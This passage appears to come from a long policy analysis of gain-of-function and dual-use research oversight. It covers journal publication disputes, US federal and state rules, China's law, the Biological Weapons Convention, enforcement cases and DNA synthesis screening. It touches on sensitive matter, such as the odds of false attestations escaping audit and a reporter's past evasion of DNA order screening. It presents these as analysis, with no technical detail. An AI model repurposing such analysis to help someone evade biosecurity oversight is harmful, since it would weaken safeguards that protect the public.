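This reasoning puts scientists in an awkward position. A paper new enough for a leading journal is unlikely to be in the public domain already. To claim the other exemption, scientists have to present their research as basic, but they usually defend risky work by pointing to practical uses such as vaccines. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who worked on the Dutch biosecurity code for researchers, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had made both arguments at different times.

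An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the work was basic research. Fouchier had received his permit, so he had no loss to remedy, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The Dutch government believed the outcome supported its approach, but Van der Bruggen's *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), a presentation given that August, described a "continuing lack of clarity about the legal basis".

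He thought a Dutch scientist with similar results would still need a permit and should go to court before applying for one. As far as he knew, neither court had addressed publication in a European journal, which readers anywhere can open within minutes. Conference talks raise the same problem. Fouchier had announced his findings at a meeting in Malta six months before the minister's letter.

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a small permanent board to advise scientists on such questions. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy regretted the decision, and van der Bruggen pointed out that neither office was independent of the government.

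### Mousepox, the 1918 virus and horsepox

In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers feared that someone could make a smallpox virus that overcame the vaccine. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), the Australian government judged publishing safer than withholding the result, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. Critics thought the information could only do harm. Other researchers at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that the team should not have done the experiment. Some experts credited the mousepox paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

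The 2005 papers on the 1918 influenza virus were the first major test of the newly formed NSABB. Together the two papers, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, revealed the genetic traits that had made the virus so deadly. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the board for advice, and its members supported publication. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, argued that the findings could help prevent another pandemic and that this far outweighed the risk. Enemark quotes a *New York Times* opinion article that took the opposite view and compared the published genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction.

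The benefit of synthesising horsepox was less obvious. In January 2018 scientists at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had synthesised the virus, a relative of smallpox that nobody had detected in the wild since the mid-1980s (Coyne, 2018, *Horsepox*). Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had funded the work in the hope of making a new smallpox vaccine. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), two of the scientists, Noyce and Evans, acknowledged that the methods could also apply to smallpox. They had informed WHO of their research, obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They argued that skilled scientists did not need a blueprint and that few others had the training and facilities to use one.

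Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, replied that the paper lowered the technical barriers to making smallpox and that its benefits did not justify doing so. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, also questioned the benefits, finding a weak scientific case for a horsepox vaccine and an even weaker business case.

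The Alberta team sought more outside advice than Canadian law seems to have required. But a review that happens only when authors request it will miss work that its authors don't consider dangerous.

### Why control at this stage comes late

Many influenza researchers had already seen the H5N1 papers by February 2012, according to Richard Ebright, the molecular biologist who later opposed ending the research pause. He told Butler that restricting the papers would therefore achieve little, and that stricter control of the research itself was more urgent. The NSABB reached a similar conclusion in March, saying that scientists should identify such problems early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready.

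Restricted sharing also requires someone with the authority to choose the readers. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no such authority existed for the H5N1 papers, because one team worked in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. Secrecy would also have been hard to maintain. If 200 people received the details and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. With 20 readers it would be 18%, but a group that small would leave out many of the laboratories that monitor bird flu.

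US export law can make it legally easier for a scientist to publish everything than to share the details with a few foreign health officials. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, an article on horsepox, explains that US research information becomes subject to export controls if researchers do not share it openly. They would then need a licence even to discuss it with people outside the country.

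Enemark proposed a permit that would let a government approve the export of research details to selected recipients. This would have given Dutch officials a third option besides allowing or refusing publication, although they would still have needed a secure way to deliver the details. Enemark accepted that sharing results this way would do less for a scientist's career than publishing a paper.

Preprints weaken editors' control further. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before a journal has reviewed it. The Boston University team released its hybrid virus study this way, so newspapers could report on it before any journal published it. An editor who later asks for cuts cannot remove copies that readers have already downloaded.

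A late attempt at secrecy can make matters worse. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over a paper draws attention to the finding and reveals to attackers which approaches experts consider most dangerous.

### The case for openness and the reply

Scientists need methods and data to check one another's results, and public health agencies need them to prepare. Supporters of openness add that censorship may lead scientists to do worrying research in secret, where fewer people can spot the danger. In 2002, when *Science* faced criticism for publishing a synthesis of poliovirus, Kennedy argued more broadly that "sticking one's head in the sand" had never been a fruitful approach to science or public policy.

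The case of a supposedly new botulinum toxin discovered in 2013 supports this view. Its discoverers withheld the genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many laboratories could look for a treatment. Secrecy also made it harder to discover that the danger was overstated. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that existing antitoxins did work.

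True information can itself enable harm, a risk known as an information hazard. Lewis and colleagues argue that the choice between openness and secrecy should depend on how much a finding adds to what is already available, and on who could use it. If an attack requires five pieces of knowledge, publishing one is much more dangerous when the other four are already public than when all five are unknown. Publishing easily discovered information adds little to the abilities of a state weapons programme, but it may help many less skilled attackers who could not have found it themselves.

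Enemark argues that collecting scattered information and explaining it clearly can save an attacker time and reduce the skill required, which weakens the common defence that a paper only combines published methods. Written instructions still leave out much of what experienced laboratory workers know, so a reader may fail to reproduce a method even when it is published in full. Lacking this knowledge probably hinders people with the least training most, but it will matter less as the techniques become cheaper and easier.

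Lewis and colleagues suggest releasing information in the way that most favours defenders over attackers. They judge that publishing the mousepox result needed a stronger justification than publishing the botulinum sequence, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could threaten civilisation, whereas the toxin would be hard to use for mass killing. Weighing the benefit to each side is a better test than asking whether a paper has any benefit, since almost every paper has some. But someone still has to estimate who the attackers are and what they know, and the NSABB's members could not agree even on what one paper showed.

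### What journals and US policy ask for now

The journals that agreed in 2003 to screen papers for misuse left publication decisions to their editors. Under the principles in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, papers should contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, but editors should consider requesting changes or rejecting a paper if the likely harm outweighs the benefit. *Nature*'s publisher now asks authors to declare hazards and experiments of concern on a reporting form, and its editors can seek specialist advice. The preprint server bioRxiv screens submissions for biosecurity risks before posting them but does not peer-review them.

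The United States Government policy of July 2026 places few firm duties on anyone at the publication stage. Authors must describe their precautions, any limits their grant imposes on information, and the status of their institution's review, but only if a publication asks them to identify research covered by the policy in their cover letters. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. The policy does not mention preprints by name.

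Universities and companies that receive federal life sciences funding have a stronger obligation. Under the policy, they "will avoid" releasing information that compromises national security or the safety and security of research, but it does not specify who decides whether a paper does so. US export controls still apply.

A funding agency has more control over projects that go through federal review, because it can put limits on sharing information in the risk mitigation plan and withdraw the grant if the team ignores them. A project that unexpectedly produces a forbidden result may have no such plan. The team must stop work and report the result, but the policy has no specific rule on whether the team may publish what it has already found.

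## Binding laws and treaties

A private laboratory that takes no federal money and publishes nothing can avoid almost every control described so far, but a legislature can pass laws that apply to it. Laws can also require a licence to hold a pathogen, punish violations with prison and stay in force when the president changes, whereas the 2024 US policy did not last long enough to take effect.

### Privately funded research

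The United States Government conceded in its July 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research would require a statute. President Trump's order of May 2025 had given officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose legislation if they lacked the powers they needed. The policy came out almost nine months after that deadline and left research without federal funding to a working group. Infection Control Today (2026) read the mention of that group as a sign that broader regulation may follow.

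Nobody knows how much research such a law would affect. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. It is unclear how much of that private research is dangerous. Companies have commercial reasons to test whether a virus can resist a new drug, but few obvious reasons to make a virus spread more easily.

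GAO and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) have both recommended extending federal oversight to some privately funded work. This would raise costs for companies and the agencies that supervise them. A law that only required companies to report such projects would cost less than a licensing system, and the reports would show whether licensing is worthwhile.

### The Select Agent Program

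The United States already licenses the possession of some pathogens. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. Congress regulated transfers of dangerous agents in 1996 and extended the rules to possession in 2002, after someone had mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators.

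The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Select Agent Program together. Before a laboratory can hold a listed agent, it must register and write plans for biosafety, security and emergencies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation checks the background of everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before registration and before each renewal, which is required at least every three years, and can arrive unannounced. A few experiments need separate approval, including some that would make a listed agent resistant to a useful drug.

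These rules apply whoever pays for the work. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration can bring up to five years in prison.

In 2022 the program's register included 187 organisations with biosafety level 3 laboratories and eight with level 4 laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service. The national total may be higher, because laboratories that hold no listed agent do not have to register, whatever their containment level.

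The agencies are often slow to add new threats to the list. They added the original SARS virus in 2012, nine years after its epidemic, and they have listed certain hybrids of the COVID-19 virus but never the virus itself. CDC acted faster on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, adding it in October 2005, the same month scientists announced they had made it.

Adding every suspect virus to the list would impose security checks on vaccine developers and other researchers, and listing a common virus would affect a great many laboratories. Licensing therefore works best for rare agents that few people need.

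### State bans

Florida became the first US state to ban research on enhanced pathogens in May 2023. The law prohibits any research "reasonably likely to create" such a pathogen, regardless of how it is funded (Florida Senate, *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited*, 2023). It exempts natural strains and any research funded or conducted before 11 May 2023.

The definition closely follows the 2017 federal one, so a pathogen must be both "highly transmissible" and "highly virulent". That wording had allowed the Wuhan bat virus experiments to avoid federal review. The federal government has since replaced it, but the Florida Senate still lists the ban, with the old definition, in the 2026 statutes.

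Florida's law has two other gaps. It defines enhanced pathogen research as creating, transferring or using an enhanced pathogen, but prohibits only research that creates one. A Florida laboratory could apparently import an enhanced virus and study it, as long as the study did not create another. The ban also applies if a federal or state agency determines that a project would create an enhanced pathogen. Federal reviewers now decide whether work is DGOF research, a different category, so they may seldom make the finding that Florida's law requires.

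The only remedy in the law is a court injunction sought by the state health department. No widely reported case has tested it. Researchers must disclose enhanced pathogen research when they apply for state or local money, but privately funded laboratories don't have to disclose theirs, so the department might never learn of a project it could stop.

According to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, a 2025 Texas Senate bill, *An Act relating to restricting research on potentially pandemic pathogens*, would impose a civil penalty of $50,000 to $100,000 on institutions that failed to report as required. Universities that broke the rules would also lose state funds. The reporting requirement would give Texas a better chance of finding violations than Florida has.

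Michigan legislators reintroduced two bills to prohibit gain-of-function research on pathogens. The state's biotechnology association, MichBio, opposed them in *Prohibition of Pathogen Gain of Function Legislation Re-Introduced*, arguing that such research had helped produce gene therapies and cancer treatments based on modified viruses. Those products are a good reason not to ban gain-of-function research in general, but they are a weak objection to a ban like Florida's, because a virus designed to deliver a gene to a patient's muscles is unlikely to cause a pandemic.

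### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create an independent board and bar agencies from funding high-risk life sciences research unless a majority of the board approved. The board would have nine members, including five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025.

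The bill covers named pathogens, such as Ebola virus and most influenza A viruses, and any other pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease. An experiment counts as gain-of-function research if it "may enhance" the transmissibility or virulence of one of these pathogens. This is a low threshold, but the bill does not ban research that meets it. The board would weigh 11 factors, including whether a safer method could provide the same benefits, and decide within 120 days.

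The federal panel created in July 2026 can only make recommendations, whereas the board's decisions would bind agencies. The board could also examine a proposal that the applicant had declared safe under penalty of perjury.

Agencies would have to notify the board at least 30 days before every life sciences award. This addresses the problem of projects that nobody refers for review, but it could create a lot of work, because NIH alone supports tens of thousands of grants. The board would need to ignore most notices to have time to review the dangerous projects.

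The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, had argued for moving the final decision from NIH to an independent commission, and its *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* endorsed the Risky Research Review Act as a way to do so. The bill also has support from both parties. A Senate committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025 (Office of Senator Rand Paul, *Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved*, 2025). The two opponents were the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*.

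An earlier version passed the committee by 8 votes to 1 but never reached a vote of the full Senate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The new version may fail that way too. Modern Action, a bill-tracking service, still listed the new Senate bill as waiting for Senate action in August 2026. Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* shows no progress on the House version since it was referred to committees in March 2025. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

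The bill covers only federally funded research, so even if it passed, it would not provide the statute that the July 2026 policy calls for. A stricter bill, described in the Office of Senator Roger Marshall's *Senator Marshall Introduces Legislation to Halt Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research*, has the same limit. It would stop all federal grants for risky gain-of-function work on potential pandemic pathogens until oversight improved. A January 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, concerns synthetic DNA.

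| Measure | Covers privately funded work | Main power | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Yes, if it uses a listed agent | Licence, inspection and criminal penalties | In force |
| Florida's ban | Yes | Injunction | In force |
| July 2026 federal policy | No, apart from reporting by institutions with federal life sciences money | Refusal or withdrawal of grants | Being phased in |
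| Risky Research Review Act | No | Binding decision on each grant | Awaiting a Senate vote when last reported |

### China's Biosecurity Law

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect on 15 April 2021, applies to research regardless of who funds it. The law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must get approval or register the project with the authorities. Individuals may not set up pathogen laboratories. An organisation that does prohibited research faces a fine of at least 1 million yuan (about $140,000), and the people responsible can lose the right to work in the field for ten years or for life.

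On paper, Chinese law covers more than US law does. An American company that modifies an unlisted virus with its own money generally needs no federal permission, whereas a Chinese company may need it. But the Chinese statute leaves ministries to decide which projects belong in each risk class, so the problem of defining them remains. The Chinese state also owns many of the laboratories it regulates, and it publishes so little about individual decisions that outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever refused a dangerous project.

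### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids member states to develop, make, store or acquire germs and toxins of kinds or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Because the ban depends on purpose, anthrax bacteria that would be unlawful in a weapons programme may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory.

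The drafters had good reasons to use a test of purpose. Vaccine makers need dangerous microbes, and the test also covers agents nobody has yet discovered. But it does not restrict risky research with a peaceful aim. The ferret experiments of 2011 were meant to improve pandemic surveillance, so they did not breach the convention, however dangerous the viruses were. An accidental release from such a project would not breach it either.

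Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. A British draft of 1969 would have prohibited research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the final treaty left this ban out. Governments would have found such a rule hard to apply, because the early stages of defensive and offensive work can look the same.

The convention also requires each state to prohibit biological weapons within its own territory. The United States did so in 1990, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In 2001 Congress made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose. These laws apply to private citizens, but they use the same test of purpose as the treaty, so they are of little use against a well-meaning scientist who plans dangerous research.

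Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to check compliance. It would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and admit international inspectors. The United States withdrew its support in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors could not reliably distinguish a weapons laboratory from a peaceful one, and that visits would put defence work and company secrets at risk. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder. Both arguments have merit. A small weapons project is easy to hide, but a cheating state that had to declare its laboratories would need to keep its false account of them consistent.

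The protocol would have made some high-risk laboratories more visible, but it would not have stopped experiments like those on ferrets. It was designed to enforce the existing treaty and kept that treaty's rule of judging research by its purpose.

As of late 2026, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022, its member states set up a working group to consider compliance, verification and other ways to strengthen the convention. They asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It missed that target, and its final deadline is the next review conference, due no later than 2027. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system to verify compliance.

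### The smallpox arrangement

The longest-lasting international restriction is on the smallpox virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory, and died. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already asking countries to give up their samples, and her death made the request more urgent. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. By 1984 only two laboratories officially held the virus, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

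Scientists at the two sites need WHO approval for research on the live virus. An expert committee has reviewed their proposals since 1999, and WHO teams inspect the laboratories about every two years. WHO also restricts how much of the virus's DNA other laboratories may hold and forbids attempts to synthesise the whole virus.

WHO's member states originally planned to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus by the end of 1993. They have repeatedly postponed the destruction so that researchers could use the virus to develop drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests. Supporters of the delay can point to tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that US regulators approved in 2018. Opponents reply that the research has little left to achieve and that no drug justifies keeping the virus forever.

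This arrangement rests on resolutions of WHO's member states, which are not legally binding, and on the consent of the two governments that keep the virus. No treaty created it, but some national laws support it. In 2004, for example, the US Congress set a minimum sentence of 25 years for anyone who makes or possesses the virus without authority.

Compliance has been mixed. The Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox virus as a weapon while it was one of the two official holders, so limiting where a virus is kept does not control how its holders use it. The vials found at NIH in 2014 were a less serious breach, but they had been forgotten for decades. Even so, no outbreak of smallpox has occurred since 1978.

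Several features would be hard to repeat with other dangerous research:

- Smallpox no longer circulates, so doctors do not need live samples to diagnose or monitor it. Wild birds carry H5N1 influenza around the world, and health laboratories have to study it.
- Most countries gained little by keeping smallpox virus once the disease had gone. Laboratories that enhance viruses stand to lose grants, publications and staff.
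- The United States and Russia could keep their own stocks while everyone else gave theirs up. A ban on enhancing viruses would require the leading scientific powers to restrict themselves too.
- Inspectors can count vials of one known virus at two sites. An experiment that makes a virus more dangerous can begin with a common strain in any suitable laboratory.

The most similar agreement supports this explanation, because it too came after the disease had disappeared. After veterinarians eradicated rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, in 2011, governments agreed to limit the virus to a few approved laboratories and to have international experts review research on it. Review of proposals by an international committee would be easier to apply to other pathogens than the two-site limit, and countries could try it with extinct influenza strains.

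### Whether national bans move research abroad

Opponents of stricter national rules argue that researchers will take their work to countries with weaker ones. The Congressional Research Service reports this argument but gives no data to support it. Competition is also a concern in Congress. In September 2026, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing called *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*, with a subtitle about US leadership in a "global race".

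Strict rules have sometimes led individual scientists to work abroad. In 1978 Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, took his team to a secure government laboratory at Porton Down in England for an experiment on the human insulin gene. The NIH Guidelines required the highest level of containment for the experiment, and he had no such laboratory available at home. In 2001 the stem cell researcher Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge, England, during the dispute over US funding for embryo research. Neither case shows how often scientists would move abroad to enhance a virus.

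The evidence that restrictions push work abroad is weaker for pathogen research. Senator Roger Marshall, who wants a permanent ban, claimed in *Congress Must Permanently End Gain-of-Function Research* that funding was "simply offshored" once the work became harder to do in the United States. The best-known overseas grant does not fit this account. In June 2014, four months before the funding pause, NIH began paying EcoHealth Alliance for the project that included the Wuhan institute. The work continued because NIH decided the pause did not cover it, which is evidence of a gap in the rule but not of research moving abroad.

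When the influenza pause ended in 2013, Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory was already in the Netherlands, restarted some of his research there while US-funded teams waited. A national restriction can therefore give foreign laboratories a lead even if no researchers move abroad.

A ban can reduce the total danger even if some of the research moves abroad. Suppose a country stops ten equally dangerous projects and two restart in other countries. The total danger falls as long as each restarted project is less than five times as dangerous as it was at home. If five restart, the total danger rises if each is more than twice as dangerous. This calculation leaves out the benefits lost at home and the foreign projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

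The share of research that moves elsewhere probably depends on the kind of restriction. A scientist who loses a grant has to find new money, a high-containment laboratory and trained staff, while a company facing a legal prohibition may already have money and a foreign branch. Governments can limit these moves by refusing to fund the same work overseas, as the July 2026 policy does for DGOF research, or by making a prohibition apply to their citizens wherever they work. State bans are the easiest to avoid, since a Florida laboratory could move its project to Georgia and keep its federal grant if the federal government still allowed the work.

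## Detecting violations, penalties and control of synthetic DNA

A Florida court can stop a forbidden experiment only if the state's health department finds out about it. Every restriction on research has this problem, because outsiders can't tell what a lab's staff plan to do by looking at the building or even the contents of its freezers. US rules have relied mainly on researchers to report their own work, with penalties for those who don't. A November 2026 policy instead restricts where researchers can buy synthetic DNA.

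### How violations come to light

Some of the best-known disputes began because the scientists made their own work public, which someone trying to hide forbidden work wouldn't do. He Jiankui announced the birth of the gene-edited twins himself, and NIH officials questioned the Boston University experiment after the team had posted it online.

Routine grant audits seldom examine the science. According to Harvard Medical School, the health department's inspector general is running a series of audits to check whether NIH grant recipients followed the rules when spending their money. The series has three active projects and should finish in the 2028 financial year. An auditor reading invoices might spot an odd purchase but would probably not notice that a virus had become more transmissible.

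Technicians, students and colleagues are more likely to notice a violation. But many of them depend on the lead scientist for a job or a degree, which they can put at risk by reporting it.

### The penalties of July 2026

Under the US government policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, an agency can revoke a violator's current grant immediately and bar the researcher, the institution or both from federal life sciences money for up to five years. One employee's violation may count against the whole university. That gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, but also a reason to keep quiet about any violations they find. Losing federal life sciences money for five years would devastate a large research university, so agencies may hesitate to impose the full penalty.

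A scientist can also lose funding for failing to "recognize and report" DGOF research that nobody anticipated. Someone who honestly misjudges an ambiguous result therefore faces the same maximum penalty as someone who conceals one, although the agency can be more lenient.

The policy also uses the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. By January 2027, agencies are to add a term to every life sciences grant and contract, requiring the recipient to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. Under the Act, the government can recover three times what it lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the government persuaded a court that a $2 million grant to a university had been a total loss, the university could owe $6 million plus penalties. The Act covers people who knew that a claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility,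 but not those who made an honest mistake.

The new term will help prosecutors but does not guarantee that they will win. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it material, so a court would still ask whether the violation was serious enough to affect payment.

The False Claims Act may do more to reveal violations than to punish them, because it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a case about falsified data in grant applications and reports, and the former employee who sued received $33.75 million. That case did not involve dangerous pathogens, but a technician who knows that a signed attestation is false could bring a similar one.

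### The odds of an audit

Each year the federal review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which scientists declare that a project meets neither DGOF definition. A false attestation therefore has at most a 25% chance of an audit.

For a laboratory that files three, the chance of escaping every audit is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The chance that at least one is audited is:

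1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

This assumes that the review body audits the full 25% and selects attestations randomly and independently. It does not account for what an audit would find. The table shows how the odds of being caught change if auditors check fewer attestations or miss half of the violations.

| Attestations audited | Violations an audit detects | Chance of catching one false attestation | Chance of catching at least one of three |
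|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All | 25% | 58% |
| 25% | Half | 12.5% | 33% |
| 5% | All | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | Half | 2.5% | 7% |

The lower rows are probably more realistic, because the policy caps the audit rate at 25% and sets no minimum. If agencies considered 10,000 life sciences proposals a year and nearly all came with negative attestations, a 25% rate would mean about ten audits every working day. An audit could also miss a great deal, because a dishonest applicant may leave the dangerous step out of the proposal. The auditors would then need laboratory records or staff interviews, and the policy does not specify whether they will get them.

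The audit rate affects a laboratory's incentive to lie. Suppose a laboratory cares only about losing months of funding. If the penalty is a five-year ban and the chance of being caught is 12.5%, lying loses it 7.5 months on average. Telling the truth about a borderline project means a federal review of about three months, and perhaps a refusal. If the chance of being caught is 2.5%, the average loss from lying drops to 1.5 months, which is less than the review takes. Few scientists would reason this way, because most also fear disgrace and don't want to start an epidemic. But the calculation suggests that the government would gain more from auditing more attestations, or auditing them more thoroughly, than from lengthening the ban.

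### The EcoHealth Alliance case

Before the new policy existed, the health department imposed a five-year ban on EcoHealth Alliance, through which NIH had funded the Wuhan institute.

In 2016 NIH let experiments on hybrid bat viruses go ahead on a condition that EcoHealth had proposed. The researchers had to stop and inform NIH immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. EcoHealth also had to submit a progress report every year.

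EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of its NIH grant was due in September 2019. NIH did not press for it until July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted it that August. The report described an experiment to learn whether wild bat viruses could infect people. Mice infected with one of the hybrid viruses became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had violated the terms of the grant by not reporting this result immediately. NIH also said that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic.

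EcoHealth responded that it had described the experiment in its April 2018 report and that nobody at NIH had objected. It also said that the figures measured the virus's genetic material, not its growth, and that the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment. It blamed the late report on NIH's online system, which it said had locked it out. NIH investigated and found no evidence of a lockout.

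The first answer is a fair criticism of NIH, whose staff had more than a year's notice and did nothing. It is a weaker defence of EcoHealth, because the grant required immediate notice, not just a mention in a yearly report. The second answer shows a problem with the condition itself, because the two sides could not agree on what to measure even with a numerical limit. The 2026 policy has no numerical limit, but it requires researchers to stop and report if their work "may" be DGOF research, which leaves less room to wait until the result is certain.

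In January 2023 the health department's inspector general criticised both NIH and EcoHealth after auditing three EcoHealth grants worth about $8 million in total. The auditors concluded that NIH had not supervised the work effectively or followed up the missing report in time, and that EcoHealth had not ensured access to the Wuhan institute's records. EcoHealth had also charged the grants about $89,000 in costs that the rules did not allow. The auditors also found that NIH had improperly cancelled one of the grants in April 2020.

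In September 2023 the department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. In January 2025, more than five years after the missing report was due, it barred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years.

EcoHealth depended heavily on federal grants, so the ban was a severe penalty. The Wuhan institute received a longer ban but still did not hand over its laboratory notebooks.

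### The laboratory in Reedley

A ban on funding does not deter a laboratory that has no grants. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse she thought was vacant. Inside she found workers, laboratory equipment and about a thousand mice. The warehouse also held samples labelled as HIV, the malaria parasite and the virus that causes COVID-19, among other pathogens. The company, Prestige Biotech, dealt in pregnancy and COVID-19 tests and had no permit to operate there.

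CDC looked through the samples and reported no select agents. A House of Representatives committee later criticised the agency for relying on labels instead of testing the samples, some of which had no readable label. Local officials reported a freezer marked "Ebola". The city destroyed the biological material in 2023, so nobody can check what it was.

Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with selling misbranded tests and making false statements, and later with fraud. No federal law required a private company to register most of the pathogens named on the labels.

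No one has shown that the company tried to make a pathogen more dangerous. The case matters because the authorities found the laboratory through the building code. The company had no grant, so it did not have to submit attestations or progress reports. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) mentions another illegal laboratory, which federal agents discovered near Las Vegas. Requiring every laboratory that keeps human pathogens to register would give inspectors a list. An operator who ignored the rule would not be on the list, but prosecutors could charge that person simply for running an unregistered laboratory.

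### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Governments can also control the materials that researchers need. Many biologists now order genes instead of extracting them from organisms. They send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA or RNA and ships it to them. The supplier sees the exact sequence ordered, so it does not have to rely on the customer's description of the project.

Synthesis screening usually works like this:

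1. The supplier confirms the customer's identity.
2. Software compares the order with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If nothing matches, the supplier fills the order.
4. If something matches, the supplier checks whether the customer belongs to a genuine institution and has a legitimate use for the material.
5. The supplier then fills the order or refuses it, and reports suspicious customers to the authorities.

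*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compared recent US, British, industry and international standards and found broad agreement that all customers should have to prove who they are, but that only those ordering sequences of concern should also have to prove they have a good reason. This keeps the burden on ordinary research low.

### Two decades of voluntary screening

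Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA before any government asked them to. In 2002 scientists in New York made poliovirus from synthetic material, without a natural sample. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to check its orders, tested software that compared them with the genomes of select agents.

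Some DNA suppliers were less careful than others about filling orders. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common practices, and they worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

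In 2009 DNA synthesis companies disagreed over the cost of screening orders. Some wanted experts to examine doubtful orders, while two large manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list, which would be faster and cheaper but less thorough. The manufacturers withdrew their plan after criticism. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still sets the industry's standard. The US government issued its own guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

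The price of DNA fell but the cost of an expert's time did not, so screening took a growing share of what a supplier earned from each order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains that a voluntary system therefore favours companies that skip the checks. Epstein and colleagues add that suppliers dislike reporting their own customers to the police. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 large suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

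In 2006, the NSABB recommended that the government tie research funding to the use of DNA suppliers that screen orders. The government did not do so until its 2024 framework, which still let suppliers choose their own screening tools, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. President Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they finished 15 months after that deadline.

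Accounts differ on what applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues say the 2025 order countermanded the screening requirement, but Harvard Medical School tells its researchers that NIH's earlier rules remain in force until the new policy fully replaces them. Following the earlier rules is the safer choice for a university.

### The screening policy of November 2026

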